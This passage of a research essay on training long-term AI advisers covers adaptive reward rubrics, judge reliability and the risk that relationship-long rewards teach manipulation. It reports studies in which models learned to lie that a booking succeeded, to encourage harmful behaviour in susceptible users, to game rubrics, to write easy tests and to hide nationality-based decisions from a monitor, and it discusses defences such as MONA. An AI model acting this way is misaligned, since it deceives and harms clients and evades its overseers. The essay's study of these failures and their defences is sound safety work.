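The methods so far start with fixed criteria. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* that the criteria should change during a conversation, because someone in distress may first need reassurance, then understanding, and later help deciding what to do.

Their method, CARE (Context-Adaptive Rubric Evolution), uses a separate model to write a new rubric at each turn. It reads the conversation so far and sets weights for three kinds of empathy: understanding the person's situation, acknowledging their feelings and helping them move forward. It also writes detailed criteria for each kind. An LLM judge scores the adviser's reply on these criteria:

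reward = sum over the three kinds of (weight × average score on its criteria)

The weights add up to 1. To train the rubric writer, Huang and colleagues first used about 1,500 example rubrics, then 2,800 pairs of replies. Three people judged which reply in each pair was better. The rubric writer received a higher reward when its rubric scored the preferred reply above the other one.

They used the resulting rewards to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for emotional support. The table compares the trained model with the best earlier method on EMPA, a test of empathy tailored to the individual.

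| Judge | Best earlier method | CARE |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.10 | 95.77 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 28.11 | 83.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.42 | 38.44 |

All three judges preferred CARE, which is good evidence of an improvement. But the gain ranges from 13 to 55 points, so its size is uncertain. CARE also used new human preference data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the rubric at each turn.

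On day 16 of the ramipril case, a rubric writer with the full record could give extra weight to the overdue test, even though the patient asked only about ibuprofen. That would be an advantage over a general rubric for ibuprofen questions. But CARE still scores one reply at a time, so it would miss the silence on day 14.

A fresh rubric could also omit duties that arose weeks earlier. The formula doesn't guarantee that a test mentioned on day 0 will reappear in the criteria on day 16. The rubric writer also reads the adviser's words, so if the adviser tells the patient that everything is fine, the next rubric may contain fewer safety criteria.

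The rewards also don't reflect how important each occasion is. Because the weights add up to 1 every time, a reply to "thank you" can earn as much as a reply about a potassium of 6.1 mmol/L. A safer design would keep each dated duty and its weight fixed until the duty closes, and regenerate only the criteria for tone and explanation.

### Judges, doctors and computing time

All four methods need more testing before anyone can rely on them for a professional relationship. Song and colleagues and Huang and colleagues tested theirs on supportive dialogues, Zhang and colleagues on household, shopping and search tasks, and Zhu and colleagues on research reports. These experiments give useful evidence about dividing credit within a conversation or task, but none involved clients who come back weeks later.

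The evidence on judges also comes from short records. In Song and colleagues' study, each dialogue had at most ten turns. Caregivers and dementia experts compared 400 pairs of results, with three people judging each pair. Preferences based on Claude's scores matched the majority's verdict 81.3% of the time. The human judges agreed only moderately with one another (kappa 0.52), and less when comparing T2-GRPO with GPT-5.4, a much closer contest (kappa 0.43). A judge reading a month's record might do worse, especially if the main fault is an omission on one particular day.

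Rare failures are harder still to check. Song and colleagues compared the safety judge they used in training with a second model and report a kappa of 0.87, with disagreements on 47 of 2,000 dialogues. Those two figures are compatible only if each judge flagged about 10% of the dialogues. Yet Claude found violations in only 2.1% of dialogues by the same trained model. If the other two judges had also flagged 2.1%, kappa would be about 0.43. Either the training judge was much stricter than Claude, or one of the figures is wrong.

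Dates make part of this easier. In A's record, code could check that the result was missing on day 14, that the text went out in time, and that nothing happened on day 23. The judge would then only have to read the five messages A sent.

Expert time is another constraint. Huang and colleagues needed 8,400 human judgements for their 2,800 pairs of replies. Collecting the same number of judgements on pairs of month-long records would take 2,800 hours of reading if a GP spent ten minutes on each record. Writing one timed rubric for each condition and then checking a sample of the scores would take GPs much less time, although they would have to revise the rubric whenever the guidelines changed.

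The same computing time also produces fewer records when each record is longer. One training run by Song and colleagues produced 10,000 dialogues, or about 90,000 caregiver replies, in 3.3 hours on 16 graphics processors. The same number of model calls would cover only about 2,900 records of 31 daily decisions, or fewer than 250 year-long records of daily decisions. The actual totals would be lower, because the model would have to read a longer history for each decision.

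Suppose the text on day 14 adds 0.20 to a record's score, and scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 0.20. A developer would need about 16 records with the text and 16 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. If an untrained adviser sends such a text in only one record in 50, collecting 16 examples takes about 800 records. By the same calculation, an act worth a single point out of 30 would take about 28,000. The same noise affects training, although training doesn't involve a significance test.

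Simulating both futures several times from the morning of day 14 would reduce the waste, because every run would test that decision. But all of the runs would share one patient and the same first two weeks, so ten of them would provide much less evidence than runs with ten different patients. A text that works on someone who forgot the test may not work on someone who is afraid of needles.

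## What rewards over a long relationship could teach an adviser

Training on a whole record credits earlier acts for later events, so an adviser could learn to send the text on day 14. But if those events include the client's own reports, or whether the client keeps writing, an adviser can also earn credit by changing what the client says or wants. This is the main objection to rewarding advisers over a long relationship, and more computing time wouldn't remove it.

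### How changing the client can raise the score

Suppose the same client, who starts with a PHQ-8 depression score of 16, spends 26 weeks with each of three advisers. The figures are invented.

| What the adviser does | Real score at the end | Score the client reports | Weeks in which the client writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps the client recover, then ends the sessions | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Discourages complaints | 16 | 5 | 14 |
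| Makes most of the client's decisions | 12 | 12 | 26 |

A developer who rewards a fall in the symptom scores clients report will most strongly reinforce the adviser that discourages complaints, and one who rewards continued contact will reinforce the adviser that makes the client's decisions. This can happen unintentionally. For example, some of a model's replies will happen to include a line such as "try not to dwell on the bad days". If clients who read it report fewer symptoms, training will make the line more common, whether or not those clients feel better.

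A rating given straight after one reply can also reward flattery, and sycophantic drift within a conversation is a familiar problem. But only rewards over a long relationship can reinforce a bad tactic for effects that appear months later. This risk grows when later rewards are discounted less, as a developer might do to teach long-term duties. Suppose discouraging complaints annoys the client and loses the adviser 10 points on day 0, then earns an extra point a day from day 30 to day 179. With a daily discount factor of 0.95, those later points are worth about 4 on day 0, too few to outweigh the loss. With a factor of 0.9965, they are worth about 105, so the adviser is rewarded for discouraging complaints.

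### Which version of the client to satisfy

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. In training, soothing Alice's worries about her health produced more satisfaction than encouraging healthy habits, so the assistant soothes her and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied, so an accurate survey of her satisfaction would show no problem, although she might have been horrified by this outcome at the start.

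Most training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model in which an AI's actions can change them. In one example, an AI can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. By Bob's original preferences, the first step is worth −100 points. Once he believes in conspiracies, he values each further step at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, converting him has a positive total score from the third step onwards.

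They also prove a more general result for a simplified case with two possible sets of preferences and a change that the AI can't reverse. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, the change is worthwhile over a long enough training horizon, however much reward it loses at first.

Shortening the horizon removes the reward for slow influence, but quick influence can still be rewarded, and a short horizon may hide the harm it does later. Clickbait, for example, gets a click today and loses the reader's trust next month. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Grading an adviser on single responses therefore protects clients from some kinds of influence but exposes them to others.

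Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing whose preferences should count, and found faults in all of them. If only the client's initial preferences count, a therapy chatbot may encourage unhealthy thought patterns that the client endorsed on arrival. If only the final preferences count, the AI is free to change the client into someone easier to please. The most cautious option allows influence only when every version of the client would prefer it to the AI doing nothing. In some of their examples, no influence meets that standard, so the AI must do nothing, which doesn't help a therapy client who came in order to change.

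### Manipulation learned from simulated users

The examples of Alice and Bob show that the incentive can exist in principle. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn to exploit it. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, talk to simulated users who gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. They then trained the model to make the approved behaviour more likely, and repeated the process several times.

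In one setting, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. They tended to give the model bad ratings when it admitted this, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. Similarly, if the GP surgery had no appointments for blood tests and an adviser lost points for every complaint, the adviser could learn to tell the ramipril patient that the test can wait.

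In a therapy setting, the model learned to encourage users who wanted approval for harmful behaviour, such as drug use. This happened even when only 2% of users rewarded such replies. The model identified these users from clues in their messages and treated everyone else properly. A developer who looked at average behaviour could easily miss the harm, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change.

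Two safeguards gave mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to discourage users from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

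These users were simulations, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The conversations were also short, and training covered one or two replies. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They expect manipulation to become more effective as training methods improve, but their experiments don't show an adviser learning to influence a client over weeks.

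Researchers have since continued to train models on simulated users. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a progression from cooperative simulated users to vague and emotional ones. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains assistants to maximise their average rating across the turns of a conversation. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) uses simulated users who want encouragement to drink, smoke or gamble, and others who are open to being dissuaded. It concludes that safety training can make harmful behaviour better or worse, depending on the design of the setting.

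One counterargument is that feedback from real people is harder to exploit than a model's prediction of it. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) makes this case for a recommender system in the Kuaishou app. Training on users' own behaviour raised the time they spent in the app by 0.299%, compared with 0.269% for training on a reward model's predictions. A system trained on real feedback can't exploit errors in a reward model, but it can still change its users. For an adviser, extra time in the app may be a sign of dependence.

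### Replies that do the client's thinking

A client could become dependent on an adviser even if it never lies. If the adviser always says what to do, the client may get less practice at deciding. Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) looked for such replies in *Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour*. They had five models reply to clients' messages from 1,576 human counselling conversations. Trained clinical reviewers then rated a sample of the replies on features such as directive advice, assumptions about the client, and closed questions.

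A risk index combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means the reply does more of the client's thinking. The models scored between 0.52 and 0.61 on single messages and between 0.48 and 0.57 in longer conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest and GPT-5.3 highest in both. Over ten turns, the models moved towards closed questions by about 0.2 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen improved in one respect, making fewer recommendations as conversations went on.

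Badawi and colleagues state that they measured patterns in replies, not harm or changes in clients' thinking. The clients had written their messages to human counsellors, so they can't have become dependent on the models. The study didn't train a model on long-term rewards, so it can't show that such rewards make replies more directive. Researchers could use its method to check for that by rating an adviser's replies before and after training.

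The index should be used with care outside counselling. On day 30 of the ramipril case, the right reply is to tell a weak patient with a potassium of 6.1 mmol/L to go to hospital. Asking an open question about how the patient feels about hospital would score better on the index but would be worse advice.

### Rewarding duties instead of satisfaction

The simplest defence is to reward an adviser for performing specified duties, not for pleasing the client. A text on day 14 then earns the same credit whether the patient is grateful or irritated. This removes the direct reward for soothing a client or keeping them in contact.

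But clients also affect which duties arise. Under the dated ramipril rubric from the previous section, a new adviser, C, might explain the blood test on day 0 and add that many people find it more trouble than it's worth. If the patient declines the test, C explains the risk and tells the GP, as the rubric requires after a refusal. The duties to chase the test then never arise, so they don't count towards the total. If C also handles the ibuprofen question and the emergency on day 30 well, it scores 21 out of 21, whereas Adviser A, which chased the missing result, scored 24 out of 30.

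A judge could mark C down for the remark about trouble but might miss a gentler hint, so it would be safer to compare refusal rates as well. If far more patients decline the test with the adviser than with GPs in similar surgeries, someone should read those conversations before the developer trains on the scores.

An adviser can also game a list of duties without influencing anyone. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training a model on weighted criteria halved its score on doctors' separate criteria. Two LLM judges that saw no rubric also preferred the medical answers the model gave before this training, in about 66% and 94% of comparisons. Training had made the answers four times as long, but length was not the main cause. A version trained to write answers 42% shorter did hardly any better on the doctors' criteria.

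That study addressed this by grouping the criteria and adding failure clauses, which cancel a group's credit if the answer has a fault such as delaying urgent care. When the researchers added an unnecessary high-risk test to an answer, the ordinary score rose by a negligible 0.3 points, while the score with failure clauses fell by 5.8. In the ramipril rubric, a similar clause could cancel the credit for explaining the test if the adviser discourages the patient from having it.

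The remedy works only within a group, so a model can still make up for failing one group by passing others. The trained model's answers were also still about 9,800 characters long, compared with 3,000 before training.

### Asking someone other than the client

Another defence is to have someone other than the client judge the outcome. A laboratory's potassium result doesn't depend on how the patient feels about the adviser. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will score it, so it can't tailor its behaviour to that person's weaknesses as it can to a client's.

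This defence is weaker in mental health, because an independent clinician still has to ask the client how they are. A client who has learned to play down bad days will probably do so with the clinician too. The clinician can ask about sleep, work and time with friends, and talk to a relative if the client agrees. An adviser could still influence these answers, but less easily than a single rating.

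An outside judge also sees only what is in the record. In the booking experiment, the filtering model caught lies more reliably than polite attempts to change the user's mind. A judge who reads only the last month of a relationship may likewise find a satisfied client and miss the earlier conversations that lowered the client's expectations.

### Rewarding a good ending

An adviser that earns points for contact earns fewer when a client recovers. At one point per week, it would earn 26 points for the dependent client in the table above and 10 for the one who recovered. A bonus for ending well would have to exceed 16 points to reverse that order. It makes more sense to give no points for contact and to reward ending the relationship well as a duty.

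*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) compares chatbots with clinical care, where the gaps between appointments let patients practise coping on their own. One participant complained that every chat ended with a series of questions, like the techniques social media companies use to keep people engaged. Another had moved away from character chatbots after learning how they manipulate users who say goodbye. These comments don't show whether training on engagement caused what the users noticed.

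A bonus for every ending would create a different problem, because an adviser could earn it by getting rid of difficult clients. All 30 simulated patients who saw the deliberately cruel AI therapist left after one session, so this rule would have rewarded it 30 times. An adviser also shouldn't earn points just for writing "see your doctor". The professional codes suggest better conditions: the client has had notice, the records have gone to the next clinician, and that clinician has accepted the case. If the client has recovered and needs nobody else, a check some months later could confirm the recovery before the adviser gets full credit.

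### Approving each step in advance

The defences so far change what the reward measures. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, instead stop later rewards from reaching earlier acts. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An overseer looks at each act when the AI takes it and estimates how useful it will be later:

ordinary reward for an act = reward now + later rewards

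MONA reward for an act = reward now + overseer's approval now

Suppose the overseer is a GP. On day 14, the GP approves of texting the patient because a text will probably lead to a test. The adviser gets its reward at once, whatever the patient does next. On day 0, adviser C's remark that many people skip the test would earn nothing from the duties that disappear later. Even if the GP overlooks the remark, there is no particular reason for training to make it more common, so the method doesn't depend on the overseer detecting every trick.

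Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, a model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to decide on the loan. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the decision that earned the reward, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, and used that difference to decide. The monitor rarely penalised this. With MONA, the decisions did not depend on nationality, and the model did about as well as it could without that information.

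In another setting, a model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests, while MONA produced better programs. In the last setting, a simple grid game, an agent could collect extra reward by blocking a camera, and MONA removed that incentive. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the contrast between ordinary training and MONA in that game. It also began testing approval that a program learns to give, which matters because no GP could assess all 31 daily decisions in every training record.

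The language model experiments had only two steps, and none involved a client who changes over time. MONA also has limits that matter for advice:

- It doesn't prevent faults within a single step, such as a flattering reply that the overseer likes.
- The adviser still has an incentive to make its act look good to the overseer.
- It can't reward a useful strategy whose value the overseer doesn't foresee.

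The last limit is that MONA can miss good strategies that experts would not foresee. Suppose a text on day 12 gets far more patients tested than one on day 14, for a reason no GP would guess. Ordinary training could discover this from the results, but MONA could not. Farquhar and colleagues compare such discoveries to a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. For ramipril the loss is probably small, because GPs already have guidelines on when to test. It could be larger in therapy, where experts know less about which message will help a particular client.

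MONA also conflicts with two ideas described earlier: rating advice after seeing its simulated consequences, and simulating both futures from the morning of day 14. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on what happened when a fixed copy of a model made the final decision, and the hidden use of nationality came back. They would rather have an overseer predict the consequences than observe them. The hindsight study gave good evidence that clients predict badly when a chatbot misleads them, but the shoppers in it couldn't check the facts, and an overseer who can is harder to mislead.

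Farquhar and colleagues considered the risks of early 2025 systems limited, so they recommended better monitoring first rather than MONA. They saw MONA as an option where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. A developer could also use ordinary training for simple duties, such as following up on a late blood test, and MONA's advance approval for conversations that could change what a client wants or reports.

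### Testing over months without training on the result

All of these incentives come from using a long record as a reward. A developer can instead run the same thirty-day simulation as a test and report the score without using it to update the model's weights. The test then can't teach the adviser to manipulate clients. The test can even include satisfaction and continued contact, which are useful warning signs when they rise without an improvement in the client's health.

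The difference is less clear once developers act on the results. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of an adviser and releases the one with the highest client satisfaction. If the versions differ only at random, the winner will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. If some versions score higher because they discourage complaints, the choice favours that behaviour. Williams and colleagues studied the version with the highest reward in each experiment because a developer would probably choose it. Choosing among ten versions exerts much less pressure than thousands of training updates, but the pressure builds if the developer repeats the choice at every release.

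Developers therefore need some measures that they don't train on. In a rerun of the medical rubric study's experiment, the score on the doctors' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps and ended at 23.8. Someone who watched only the criteria used in training would have missed the drop. Using the doctors' criteria to decide when to stop training would also steer the model a little, so a final check should use cases and measures that played no part in that decision.

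For an adviser, that check could include an interview by a clinician who has not seen the adviser's notes, how often clients decline recommended tests, and how well clients handle a new problem during a month without the adviser.
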